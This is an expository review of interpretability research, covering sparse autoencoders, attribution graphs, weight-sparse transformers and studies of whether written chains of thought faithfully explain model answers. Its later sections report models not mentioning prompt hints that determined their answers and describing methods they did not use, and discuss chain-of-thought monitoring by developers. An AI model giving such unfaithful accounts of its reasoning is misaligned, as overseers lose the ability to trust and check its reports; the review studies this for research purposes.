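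With LCBM, participants found the intruder up to 25% more often and the completing image up to 64% more often. They also gave each LCBM concept names that were closer in meaning, as measured by a language model. These are part-level tests, like the consistency scores for prototypes, and a theme that people recognise and name alike may still have little to do with the class. In one example, LCBM identifies a dark-eyed junco, a small bird, from concepts that appear to represent eyes and beaks, wings, and tree trunks.

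The tests also leave out most of what LCBM knows about a concept in a given image. Each concept has a score of 0 or 1 and an *embedding*, a list of numbers that can record details such as the colour and size of a vehicle. The total for a class is

total = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + …

where c₁, c₂ and so on are the scores. The weights w₁, w₂ and so on are not fixed, because a neural network calculates them from the embeddings for each image. "Wings" could therefore add 3 to the total for a junco in one photograph and subtract 2 in another, although its score is 1 in both. The scores are as hard as Havasi and colleagues could wish, and the additional information reaches the decision through the weights. A reader can check the sum for one image but can't use it to predict the next.

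De Santis and colleagues tested how the whole model responds to changes in its concepts. Unlabelled concepts have no true values to substitute, so the researchers switched scores at random and checked that accuracy fell. It generally did, which shows that the classifications depend on the concepts, but not that they do so in the way the names people gave those concepts would suggest. Testing that would have required asking participants to predict a classification from the concepts they had named.

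## Features and circuits in language models

The developers of a concept bottleneck model decide in advance what its internal values should stand for. Nobody does this for a language model, so researchers must first find units inside it that a person can understand. Most language models are transformers, which split text into *tokens* (words or pieces of words), process them in layers and predict the next token. In each layer, *attention* moves information between tokens, and a set of neurons then processes the information at each token.

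Neurons are the obvious units to read, but a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A common explanation is *superposition*, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several of them. Suppose a layer has only two neurons but needs to represent three concepts. It could use these values:

| Concept in the text | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
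|---|---|---|
| Cats | 1 | 0 |
| Taxes | 0 | 1 |
| Pianos | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Neuron 1 responds to cats and pianos, and neuron 2 responds to taxes and pianos. Neither neuron has a single meaning, but their values together identify which concept a text mentions, provided that texts rarely mention more than one of the three.

A *sparse autoencoder* tries to recover the separate concepts. It is a second, simpler network that researchers train on the values x from one layer of the finished model. It turns x into a much longer list h, in which most entries are zero, and then rebuilds x from that list. Each entry measures how active one *feature* is, and each feature corresponds to a fixed pattern of neuron values, called its direction. In a standard version, training minimises

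‖x − x̂‖² + λ(h₁ + h₂ + …)

Here x̂ is the rebuilt version of x, the entries of h are never negative, and λ sets how strongly training discourages activity. Suppose the autoencoder has one feature for each row of the table. It can rebuild the piano values from the piano feature at strength 1 or from the cat and tax features at 0.71 each. Both are accurate, but the penalty is λ × 1 for the first and λ × 1.42 for the second, so training favours the single feature.

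The same penalty can also favour a wrong answer. If a text mentions both cats and taxes, both neurons have the value 1. The penalty for the two correct features is λ × 2, while the piano feature at strength 1.41 produces the same values with a penalty of only λ × 1.41. The autoencoder may therefore detect pianos in a text that doesn't mention them.

### Descriptions that predict when a feature is active

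An autoencoder often has tens of thousands of features, too many for people to describe by hand. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trace the usual solution to Bills and colleagues (2023). A language model reads passages in which a neuron is active and writes a short description of what they have in common. A language model then uses the description to predict how active the neuron will be on each token, and the description's score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity.

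Because this takes a lot of computation, researchers now often score features with simpler tasks that Paulo and colleagues proposed in 2024. In *detection*, the language model is given the description and picks out the passages that contain tokens on which the feature is active. In *fuzzing*, it is given passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the feature is active on those tokens.

These part-level tests do not measure how the network uses the feature. If the description is "names of months" and the feature is active on "March" and "June" but not on "Paris", the description will score well even if the feature has no effect on the model's output.

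### High scores in networks with random weights

If high scores showed that a network had learned meaningful concepts, then features from a network that had learned nothing should score badly. Heap and colleagues tested this on models from Pythia, a family of open language models. The ones they used had between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with three kinds of untrained network:

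- the trained model with every weight replaced by random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the original weights
- the same, except that the model kept its trained embeddings for tokens at the input and output
- the model as it was before training began

As a control, they replaced each token's embedding in the trained model with new random numbers every time the token occurred, so no token had a consistent representation.

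The autoencoders had 64 times as many features as the layer had values, with 32 active at a time. Heap and colleagues sampled 100 features from each autoencoder, had a version of Llama 3.1 describe them, and scored the descriptions by fuzzing. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while those for the control were close to chance. The random versions of the smallest models scored lower than the trained ones. Earlier work on one-layer transformers also found a clear difference between trained and random networks, so training sometimes affects the scores.

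A random network can't predict text, but its internal values still depend on which tokens it receives. An autoencoder can therefore find a feature that is active only on "Tuesday", which is easy to describe. To check for such features, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained models, the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if the features became more abstract. In the random networks, it was generally smaller and did not increase in the same way. The average scores did not reflect this difference between the features of the two kinds of network.

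The descriptions of the random networks' features were correct in that they predicted when the features were active, but this does not show that the network had learned to compute something with them. Heap and colleagues recommend always comparing scores with those from a randomised network. They tested only one family of models, one collection of text and one model for writing descriptions, and they do not claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained networks than in random ones.

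A more direct check is to replace a layer's values with the autoencoder's reconstruction of them and measure how much worse the language model's predictions become. This tests all the autoencoder's features together. It is meaningful only for a trained model, because a model with random weights predicts poorly with either set of values.

### Feature scores and steering

Knowing when a feature is active also doesn't show what making it more active will do. Researchers *steer* a model by adding a feature's direction to its internal values while it writes, for example to make it write about cake. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether autoencoders with more interpretable features are also better for steering. They trained 90 autoencoders on three open language models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity.

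A language model described 1,000 features from each autoencoder and predicted which new passages would activate them. The researchers then used 100 of these features to steer the model under study while it answered ordinary instructions. Another language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for expressing the feature's concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The steering score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a fluent answer that ignored the concept scored 0.

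Wang and colleagues compared the two rankings of the autoencoders using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the rankings agree on every pair and −1 if they disagree on every pair. They found a τ of 0.30. Leaving ties aside, this means the autoencoder with the more interpretable features was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. τ was highest, at 0.54, for autoencoders with about 50 features active per token, and was −0.22 for those with about 520. Each of these last two figures comes from only 15 autoencoders, and the negative one is not statistically significant.

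Many features had little effect on the output. To find the ones that mattered, the researchers amplified each feature and measured how much this changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. Choosing the features with the largest changes improved steering by 52.5% on average over the best earlier selection method. Among these features, the relationship with interpretability fell to about zero. The paper's overview diagram describes this second comparison as one between interpretability and the gain from selecting features, which differs from the final steering score.

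The study compares averages for whole autoencoders, so it can't show whether, within one autoencoder, the features with clear descriptions are better for steering than the others. But someone choosing an autoencoder for steering would learn little from its interpretability score.

### Features that depend on the other features

When researchers train a larger autoencoder on the same layer, one feature often *splits* into several narrower ones. The 2024 paper *A is for Absorption* studied this by training simple classifiers to recognise a word's first letter from only one feature, then from two, and so on. A second feature made little difference for N but improved the classifier considerably for L, which indicates that the autoencoder had divided "begins with L" between two features.

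Another problem, *absorption*, occurs when a feature fails to activate on some inputs that fit its meaning. Suppose one feature stands for "begins with L" and another for lions. The word "lion" should activate both, with a penalty of λ × 2 if each has a strength of 1. If the lion feature's direction also includes the pattern for "begins with L", it can reconstruct the same values alone with a penalty of λ × 1.41, assuming the two patterns are at right angles. Training therefore favours an autoencoder in which "begins with L" is inactive on "lion".

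A person who looks at examples of the first feature will still describe it as "words that begin with L", and the description will score well if the test includes few exceptions. Like a rule in an ordered list, the feature has exceptions that depend on other parts of the explanation. *A is for Absorption* reports that absorption is more common in larger and sparser autoencoders, so narrower features and shorter explanations of each token can make some features' meanings less accurate.

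In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe a simple test for splitting. They wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, completes with the word "during". A feature that simply made the model say "during" would have been active on all twelve, but they found no such feature. Each relevant feature was active on only some of the prompts, and the features became less general as the set of features grew.

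### How a language model adds 36 and 59

To explain an output, researchers also need to know how the features affect one another. A *circuit* is a group of connected units that produces a behaviour. Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic developed the *attribution graph* to show the circuit behind a single output.

They start by training a *cross-layer transcoder*, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but learns to reproduce the output of the model's neurons from their input. Its features can affect all later layers. They then substitute these features for the neurons and run the model on one prompt. The graph has a node for each active feature, each token in the prompt and each likely output. It also has *error nodes*, which represent the difference between the neurons' actual output and the features' reproduction of it. Error nodes affect other nodes, but they have no description, and the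 graph can't show what caused them.

An edge between two nodes represents a direct influence. If a feature has an activity of 2 and its connection to a second feature has a weight of 0.5, the edge has a value of 1. A feature's incoming edges add up to its total input, and the feature is active if that total exceeds a threshold. The calculation is this simple because the researchers fix attention at its values on the prompt. They then remove the least influential nodes and edges and group similar features by hand.

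One of their examples is the prompt "calc: 36+59=", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with 95. The graph shows two main routes to the answer:

1. On one route, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that combination. This activates a feature for sums that end in 5.
2. On the other, features for the approximate sizes of the two numbers activate a feature for sums of around 92.
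3. The results of the two routes together favour sums whose last two digits are 95.

The "ends in 5" feature would also fit 85, and the "around 92" feature would also fit 91 or 93. The model gets the answer by combining the two features, and nobody could predict that answer from either one alone.

To check the graph, the researchers reversed the sign of some features' activity in the original model. When they suppressed "ends in 6", the features for the last digit became weaker, while the feature for sums around 92 was mostly unaffected. The model then answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit but kept the tens digit. However, suppressing "ends in 9" produced 91, not the 92 that the same reasoning would predict. The graph was right about the two routes, but the exact answer could not be predicted from it.

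Single features were easy to misread, even for addition. The researchers had at first taken the feature for "6 plus 9" to be a feature for sums that end in 5, because of what came next in the sample texts. For addition, they could run all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and see exactly when each feature was active. They can't do this for a feature that is active when the model refuses a request, for example, and they expect to make more mistakes with such features.

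### Clear features in uninformative graphs

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used attribution graphs to study many other behaviours of Claude 3.5 Haiku, including rhyming and refusals. They estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they present are successful ones, and they write that even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) also says the graphs only partially reveal a model's steps.

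Sometimes every feature in a graph is understandable, but the graph leaves out the important step. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, the model correctly answers "B" to a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. In the graph, a feature for tokens that follow "(b)" leads to the answer. This is accurate but doesn't explain how the model identified 1945 as the correct year. That step happens in the attention, which the method treats as fixed. In another case, the model refused a request for malware written in scrambled letters. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled text were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the cause of the refusal.

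Two scores measure how much of the calculation passes through error nodes. The *completeness* score is the share of the input to important nodes that comes from features or tokens instead of errors. The stricter *replacement* score counts only influence that the graph can trace all the way from the prompt to the output. Small gaps at each step can add up to a large gap over the whole explanation. If errors contribute 10% of the input at every step, completeness is 90%, but the traceable share over a path of three steps is only 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%.

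*Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) presents a new way of training transcoders and tests it on 100 prompts. The best version had a completeness score of 0.902 and a replacement score of 0.617, compared with 0.894 and 0.577 when every layer had a fixed number of active features. So even in the best version, nearly 40% of the influence on the output could not be traced back to the prompt.

Making a graph small enough to read removes still more. For one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues report a completeness of 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with 55, and 0.58 with 27. People also have to group and interpret the remaining features. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the method to models that process images and text, and human experts still derive the final circuit from the graph.

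The intervention tests partly support the graphs. Lindsey and colleagues labelled and grouped the features before measuring the effects of changing them, so they could not adjust the labels to fit the results. In a broader test, Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the effect of removing the first feature from the model. But in the individual examples, they usually changed whole groups of features and chose the layers where the effect was largest, so these tests were not very strict.

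They also compared how the original model and the version with substituted features responded to the same change. The responses were similar one layer later, but the differences grew in later layers. Larger transcoders had better automatic scores for their features but showed signs of reproducing these responses slightly less faithfully. Judging the transcoders by their features alone would have favoured the larger ones and missed this possible loss of faithfulness.

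### Networks trained to have small circuits

Researchers can train a model to be easier to read, instead of adding readable features to a finished one. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small language models on Python code and forced most of their weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

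They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to end a piece of quoted text. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects that a quotation mark has occurred, and another records whether it was single or double. Attention uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's information to the end of the text.

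Gao and colleagues then tested whether the circuits were complete. When they fixed everything outside a circuit at its average value, the model could still do the task. When they fixed the circuit this way and left the rest intact, the model performed much worse. They caution that this method is not a perfect measure of faithfulness.

Predicting a mistake was a better test of whether they understood the whole. In another task, the model must close a list with one bracket, or with two if the list is inside another list. Its circuit detects opening brackets, averages this signal over all preceding tokens, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. Two opening brackets among ten tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give only 0.05. The researchers therefore expected the model to treat long nested lists as simple ones, and it did. They could also make it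 add an extra bracket to a simple list by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before it. Someone who knew only that one unit represents "nesting depth" would not have expected either mistake, because both result from the averaging.

The dilution of the signal in long lists misled ordinary models of similar ability as well as sparse ones. But Gao and colleagues chose the three circuits they analysed by hand because they looked simple, and each took about a day. Circuits for harder tasks still contain units with several functions. Some units also carry information in how strongly they activate, as the leaking concept values did, so a description of when they activate is incomplete. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and the researchers doubt they will ever match the most capable models.

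Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tried to describe single weights. They set one weight to zero, found the tokens where this most changed the model's predictions, and had a language model write a short program to identify such tokens. They scored each program by restoring the weight only on the tokens it identified, and then only on the other tokens.

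For example, suppose removing a weight increases the model's prediction error by 10 units. Restoring it where the program applies reduces the increase to 2, so the program accounts for 80% of the effect. Restoring it everywhere else reduces the increase only to 9, so those places account for 10%. The score is the lower of 0.8 and 1 − 0.1, which is 0.8. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim required a score of at least 0.75 and a program that applied to no more than half of all tokens. Unlike a score for when a feature is active, this score measures whether the weight affects the output.

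The researchers repeated the test on ten new samples of text. In the code model by Gao and colleagues, 15.0% of the sampled non-zero weights reliably passed, compared with 9.6% in a sparse model trained on simple stories, 1.5% in an ordinary model trained on the same stories, and 0.4% in a Pythia model with 70 million parameters. The models ranked in the same order when the researchers used other language models to write the programs, but the percentages in their less strict tests changed by up to about 30 points. The share of interpretable weights therefore depends partly on how good the language model writing the programs is.

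Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that their descriptions show when a weight matters but not what it computes. Most of the programs used only one token or its immediate neighbours, though the circuits containing these weights can depend on much earlier text. In one neuron that responds to numbers, different weights responded to numbers with one, two or three digits. "Detects numbers" would be a fair description of the neuron but would omit these differences.

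### Features as raw material

Researchers who study features do not generally claim that a list of clear features explains a network. Lindsey and colleagues call features building blocks and write that identifying them "is not sufficient to understand the model". Ameisen and colleagues read features separately for the same practical reason that other researchers divide up large networks, then connect the features and test the circuit. The results for random networks are mainly a problem for researchers who only read the features, but they also make the scores less useful for choosing which features to build on.

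A few clear features can also be useful without an account of the whole network. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features for Texas and activated the features for California, found with a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". They needed attribution graphs to find the right features, but they did not need to know everything else the model does with them. Replacing Texas with a place that was not a US state sometimes took a stronger intervention.

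Features that are unclear by themselves can also be useful. Ameisen and colleagues applied the same kind of analysis to a prompt about which sport Michael Jordan plays, and one of the features they included for Jordan responded even more strongly to the word "synergy". A part-level test would probably have scored it poorly. They kept it because "synergy" did not occur in the prompt, so the feature could only be responding to Jordan.

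## Written reasoning read sentence by sentence

Researchers have to find a language model's features and describe them before anyone can read them. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text, often called a *chain of thought*, can be read without any added description. Asked for the perimeter of a right-angled triangle with short sides of 5 and 12 cm, a model might write that it needs the third side, use Pythagoras' theorem to get 13, add the three sides and answer 30 cm. Anyone who remembers some geometry can understand each sentence, so the reasoning will almost certainly pass a test that judges its sentences separately. But it explains the answer only if a reader can tell which sentences the answer depended on.

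In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a language model classify 1,000 recent papers on chains of thought. In 21.7% of them, a method or safety argument relied on the chain of thought accurately describing the model's computation. The same was true of 14 of the 35 papers on medical AI.

Barez and colleagues set four conditions for such an account. The steps must affect the answer, the answer must result from the reasoning alone, the text must include every important cause, and the reasoning should be sound. They call the four jointly necessary but also say soundness isn't strictly required, since a model may reason badly. A reader can check soundness from the text, but the other three conditions depend on what the model would have done with a different text or prompt.

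A missing cause is especially hard to notice. If a hint in the prompt determined the answer and the written reasoning doesn't mention it, judging the sentences one by one won't reveal the omission. Barez and colleagues cite tests in which researchers put a hint at the answer in the prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%, though Barez and colleagues also cite a warning that such tests can overstate the problem.

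### Which earlier sentence mattered?

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which sentences influenced a later one. They had two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, write reasoning for 15 easy problems from GSM8K, a collection of school maths questions. They then measured the influence of an earlier sentence on a later one, the target, in three steps:

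1. They deleted the earlier sentence and kept all the others before the target.
2. They had the model write the next sentence again, with randomness turned off so that only the deletion could make a difference.
3. Another language model rated how similar the new sentence was to the target on a ten-point scale. A rating of 2 or less counted as influence and 8 or more as none. The researchers did not use the cases in between.

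Eighty native English speakers with at least a bachelor's degree each answered 50 questions. Each question showed the problem, the reasoning up to the target sentence, and four marked sentences. Participants had to pick the only one of the four that had influenced the target. As a hint, they saw the beginning of the sentence the model wrote instead when the influential one was missing.

Participants were right 29.0% of the time on average, compared with 25% for guessing. The best participant scored 48%. A scientific background, more education, familiarity with reasoning texts and more time spent on a question made no significant difference to accuracy.

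Majority votes were only somewhat better. On 25 of the 50 questions, at least half of the participants chose the same sentence, and that choice was right 40% of the time. (The paper's abstract gives 42%, but 40% is the figure in its results and corresponds to 10 questions out of 25.)

Participants scored 37.8% on texts by DeepSeek-R1 but only 20.9% on those by Qwen3-32B, which is worse than guessing. One of the published questions suggests what drew them to the wrong sentences. In it, a model calculates that 16 glasses cost $64, with every second glass discounted, and then writes "Wait, is that right?" Most participants chose the sentence where it calculates the discounted price, but the correct choice was the opening sentence, "Okay, let's see." Without that sentence, the model went on to state the total instead of checking it.

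Participants probably looked for the sentence whose content the target used. But in these short problems, the same facts usually appear in the question or in other sentences, so deleting one mention changes little. The low scores show that people can't predict how a model will react to a deletion, but the study did not measure whether the deletions changed the final answer, so the scores don't show that people misunderstand why the answer is $64. Levy and colleagues treat passing the test as necessary for understanding the text, arguing that conclusions based on wrong dependencies may also be wrong.

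### Measuring a sentence's effect on the answer

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) measured how much each sentence of a model's written reasoning affects its final answer. They used ten hard maths problems that a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem, they took one correct and one incorrect reasoning text, with an average length of 144 sentences. They had the model continue 100 times from just after each sentence and 100 times from just before it. From the second group, they kept only the continuations that began with a sentence different in meaning from the original. They rated a sentence as more important the more the two groups' final answers differed.

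Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt, including those that reversed an earlier step, had more influence than sentences that recalled facts or did calculations. An older test, which interrupts the model after each sentence and has it answer immediately, ranked calculations first. The rankings differ because a calculation improves the answer the model could give at that point, even if an earlier plan had already made the calculation almost inevitable.

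In one example, the model was asked how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. It began by reasoning that five digits of four bits each make 20. In sentence 13, it set out to convert the number to decimal first, and its chance of reaching the correct answer, 19, rose sharply. The older test missed this sentence because the model had not yet done the conversion.

Bogdan and colleagues also measured how much attention later sentences paid to each sentence, and what happened when they blocked that attention. Both measures agreed with the first only weakly, with average rank correlations of 0.22 and 0.20. The researchers consider this agreement meaningful because the measures are noisy and capture partly different things. But because the agreement is weak, the choice of measure affects which sentences appear to matter.

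Readers would have less need of such measurements if important sentences looked important. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested this. They defined a step's importance as

(chance of reaching the original answer after the step) − (chance before it)

and estimated each chance from 50 continuations. A step counted as consequential if they could be confident that it changed the chance by more than 10 percentage points. In texts by Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, only 1.8% of steps did. Two steps in one geometry solution both begin "Alternatively, maybe" and suggest that there is an error. The first, about the problem setup, had no effect. The second, about the coordinates of a particular point, raised the chance from about 52% to 94%.

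Du and colleagues then had language models judge the importance of steps from the text, and scored them on how well they picked out consequential steps without including others. The best of these judges scored only a ninth of the ceiling set by measurement noise. Judges trained on measured examples reached 0.28 to 0.30 on solutions with wrong answers, where the ceiling was about 0.6. On correct solutions, they reached at most 0.10, with a ceiling of at least 0.51. The step where a solution goes wrong was therefore easier to find than the step where it comes right. This may be partly because the small model often made its mistake in the sentence that stated the final answer, which is easy to spot.

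### A clear step that makes no difference

Suppose a model has to work out Ana's change when she buys four pens at £3 each and pays with a £20 note. It writes:

1. Ana buys four pens.
2. Each pen costs £3.
3. The pens cost 4 × £3 = £12.
4. Her change is £20 − £12 = £8.

A researcher changes the £12 in step 3 to £15, deletes step 4 and has the model continue. It writes "Her change is £20 − £12 = £8", as before. The model reaches the same answer when step 3 is wrong, so it must be able to get the £12 from somewhere else, most likely the question. Yet every step of the original was clear and correct, and a reader would naturally conclude that the £8 came from step 3. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) makes the general point that a text can appear sufficient for the answer while the model answers directly from the prompt.

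Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, ran this kind of experiment on thousands of problems, mainly with Gemma-2-9B, a small open model. They used only problems the model had first answered correctly. The table shows how often an altered step led to a wrong answer.

| Problems | Model's usual accuracy | Wrong after an altered step |
|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
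| Knowledge questions (MMLU) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

On school maths, the model almost always behaved as in the example with the pens. On harder problems, it followed the altered step more often. Jia and Mu altered numbers in the first row and statements in the other two, so they also tried the reverse. Altered statements misled the model on 6.5% of school maths problems, and altered numbers misled it on 64.5% of multi-step arithmetic problems from the hard set. They conclude that difficulty matters far more than the kind of alteration. But on the hard set's arithmetic, altered statements misled the model at most 24.2% of the time, so the kind of alteration mattered there too.

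An unchanged answer does not prove that the model did not use the step. Sometimes the model corrected the error, in which case the altered step did affect what it wrote. A model may also have several ways to reach an answer and use one when another fails. Barez and colleagues describe a model that still gave 12 as the square root of 144 after researchers deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12". The model might have used that step originally and retrieved the result from memory only when the step was gone. Researchers face the same difficulty when they remove the parts of a synthetic bird one at a time. Altered texts may also be so unlike what a model would normally write that its response is weak evidence of its usual behaviour.

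Single steps can seem unimportant even if the text as a whole is essential. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), which evaluates 16 leading models, uses "scaffolding" for cases where writing out the reasoning greatly improves accuracy but the particular steps are interchangeable. It uses "decoration" for cases where even the whole text doesn't improve accuracy. On 486 medical questions, removing any single step changed the answer less than 2% of the time. To tell whether this is scaffolding or decoration, researchers also have to compare the model's accuracy with and without the whole text.

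### When a model has to write things down

A chain of thought can be useful evidence even if it is incomplete. Barez and colleagues accept that it need not mention every internal calculation. They recommend that people keep using chains of thought for communication and monitoring, but check them further before treating them as explanations. Relying on the text is easier to justify when a task is too hard for the model to do without writing.

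*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) explains why with an analogy. A person is solving a problem on a whiteboard, but their memory is wiped every ten seconds and they can add only one word each time. If the problem takes longer than ten seconds, they have to write intermediate results on the board. A language model likewise does a limited amount of computation for each token, and later computation depends only on the text so far. On a long enough problem, the answer therefore has to depend on what the model has written.

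But the board may not show how you got each result, and its words may mean something different to an observer than they do to you. *State over Tokens* gives the example of a program that computes the sequence 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, using the earlier numbers to find each new one. Another program could add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 when it reads them back. It would work just as well, but it would write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52. The last number depends on all the earlier ones, but someone who took the written numbers at face value would misunderstand every one.

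This shows that such cases are possible, but not that they are usual for language models. In Jia and Mu's experiment, the model reused words or numbers from the altered step more often when it went wrong than when it ignored the alteration. It apparently used the false content roughly as a person would. For tasks like these, a reader who spots a false step has good reason to doubt the answer.

Du and colleagues' results also support this limited use. On problems like the ones in training, their better trained judges selected the 0.5% of steps they considered most important in wrong solutions, and 55% to 60% of those steps were consequential. Someone looking for the source of a mistake could save a lot of reading this way, even without a full explanation of the solution.

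On easy tasks, a model can describe a valid method that it did not use. After Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one, but its attribution graph showed the two parallel routes instead. The model wrote this description after answering and did not need written steps to do the sum.

### Legibility and faithfulness in 2026

Individual sentences in the newest models' reasoning are not always easy to read. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reviews what three leading developers had published by mid-October 2026. Google DeepMind rates the legibility of its models' reasoning and describes Gemini 4 Argon's as legible and informative. But when OpenAI published excerpts from its agents' reasoning in an incident report, it added plain-language versions, presumably because readers would have struggled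 with the originals.

None of the three developers reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. According to Davies and Bearman, Anthropic's audits consistently find some unfaithful reasoning, though less in more powerful models. Google DeepMind does not systematically include faithfulness tests in its safety reports. OpenAI's results suggest that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is less faithful in some situations than that of an earlier model. OpenAI also reports that Astra can do a much wider range of tasks without writing any reasoning. The argument that a model has to write its reasoning down therefore applies to fewer tasks than before.

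Measurements of faithfulness also vary with the method. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites a finding that the choice of classifier, the program that decides whether a text acknowledges a hint, can change the result by up to 30 percentage points. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) finds no consistent relationship between correct answers and faithful reasoning across models and datasets.

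Training can improve legibility and faithfulness together. In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026), training a model only for faithfulness raised its average legibility score by 1.5 points, while training it only for correct answers lowered the score by 2.1 points.

Depending on how researchers define legibility, a more legible text can explain the answer less well. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) marks a text down for length, repetition and backtracking, and also tests whether a weaker model can continue it. Backtracking makes a text harder to follow, but Bogdan and colleagues found that backtracking sentences were among the most influential. Training a model to avoid them could make the text easier to read by removing steps that had changed the answer.

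Cutting the end of a text may do less harm. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's answer often becomes fixed in a single step, well before the model stops writing, and that later steps don't change the answer's probability. Stopping at that point shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with almost no loss of performance. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) also found that late steps contribute little, but only from a much later point, usually at least 70% of the way through.

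## Formal conditions for judging a whole by its parts

A few researchers have tried to state general conditions under which understanding a model's parts amounts to understanding the model. Merry and colleagues want a test that a developer could pass and a regulator could check, because people now tend to recognise an explainable model by intuition. Their test requires an explanation of every part and a separate one of every combination of parts.

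### Structural and compositional coverage

Merry and colleagues define an explanation as a representation of a model in some language, for a particular audience and purpose. A model is explainable if some such representation is accurate, understandable to its audience, and fit for its purpose. The same description may therefore explain a model to a statistician but not to a patient.

One way to divide a model into parts is to draw it as a graph, in which each node is an input or an operation and each connection carries a value from one node to the next. Researchers can then attach *annotations* to pieces of the graph. Each annotation consists of a piece, a hypothesis about what it does, and evidence for the hypothesis. For example, the hypothesis might be that a piece gives risk a U-shaped curve with its lowest point at age 50. If the piece computes β × (age − 50)² and β is positive, the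 formula proves the hypothesis. If the formula is too complicated to analyse, a researcher can remove the piece and check whether the U-shaped curve disappears.

The evidence can take any form the audience accepts. It concerns only the model, so a model can have a complete and correct explanation and still be wrong about the world. By this standard, a list of the most important words in a text is not an explanation, because it contains no claim about what the model does with those words. It can only be evidence for such a claim.

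A *leaf annotation* explains one piece in isolation. Leaf annotations have full *structural coverage* when they account for every node. Suppose an input feeds two hidden nodes, both of which feed the output, and someone explains only the route through the first hidden node. Merry and colleagues count the first hidden node and the output as covered, which is two of the four nodes. The input doesn't count because one of its two connections is unexplained.

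A *composition annotation* explains the place where the outputs of several pieces meet, with its own hypothesis about how they combine and its own evidence. In the example with age and blood pressure, leaf annotations can describe both risk factors perfectly without showing how the model combines them. Suppose a patient's age factor is 3 and treatment would lower the blood pressure factor from 4 to 2. If the model adds the factors, its output falls by 2, from 7 to 5. If it multiplies them, the output falls by 6, from 12 to 6. If it adds both factors and their product, the output falls by 8, from 19 to 11. A doctor who understood both factors but not how they combine could not say how much the treatment would change the output.

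A combination explained in a composition annotation can serve as a single unit in later annotations. *Compositional coverage* is complete when every combination has such an annotation, up to a final annotation that runs from the model's inputs to its output.

### What the criterion decides

Under Merry and colleagues' criterion, a model is *inherently explainable* if it has an explanation with valid leaf annotations, both kinds of coverage and a final annotation that spans the whole model. They present this condition as sufficient but not necessary, so a model that fails it may still have an explanation of another kind. One of their formal definitions contradicts this by using "if and only if". The weaker claim, that the condition is only sufficient, is easier to defend because nobody can rule out every other way of explaining a model.

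They also distinguish an explainable model from an *explained* one. A suitable explanation may exist even if nobody has written it yet.

In a linear model with 10,000 inputs, each weight is easy to explain, and a composition annotation can truthfully state that all 10,000 contributions are summed. Formally, this gives full coverage of both kinds. Merry and colleagues reply that people learn from the statement only that the model is linear, so it would not help most audiences. They would accept an explanation that combined the inputs in meaningful groups, such as demographic factors and laboratory results, if such groups existed. The original explanation therefore fails the requirement that the audience understand it, and inspecting the graph cannot show whether that requirement is met.

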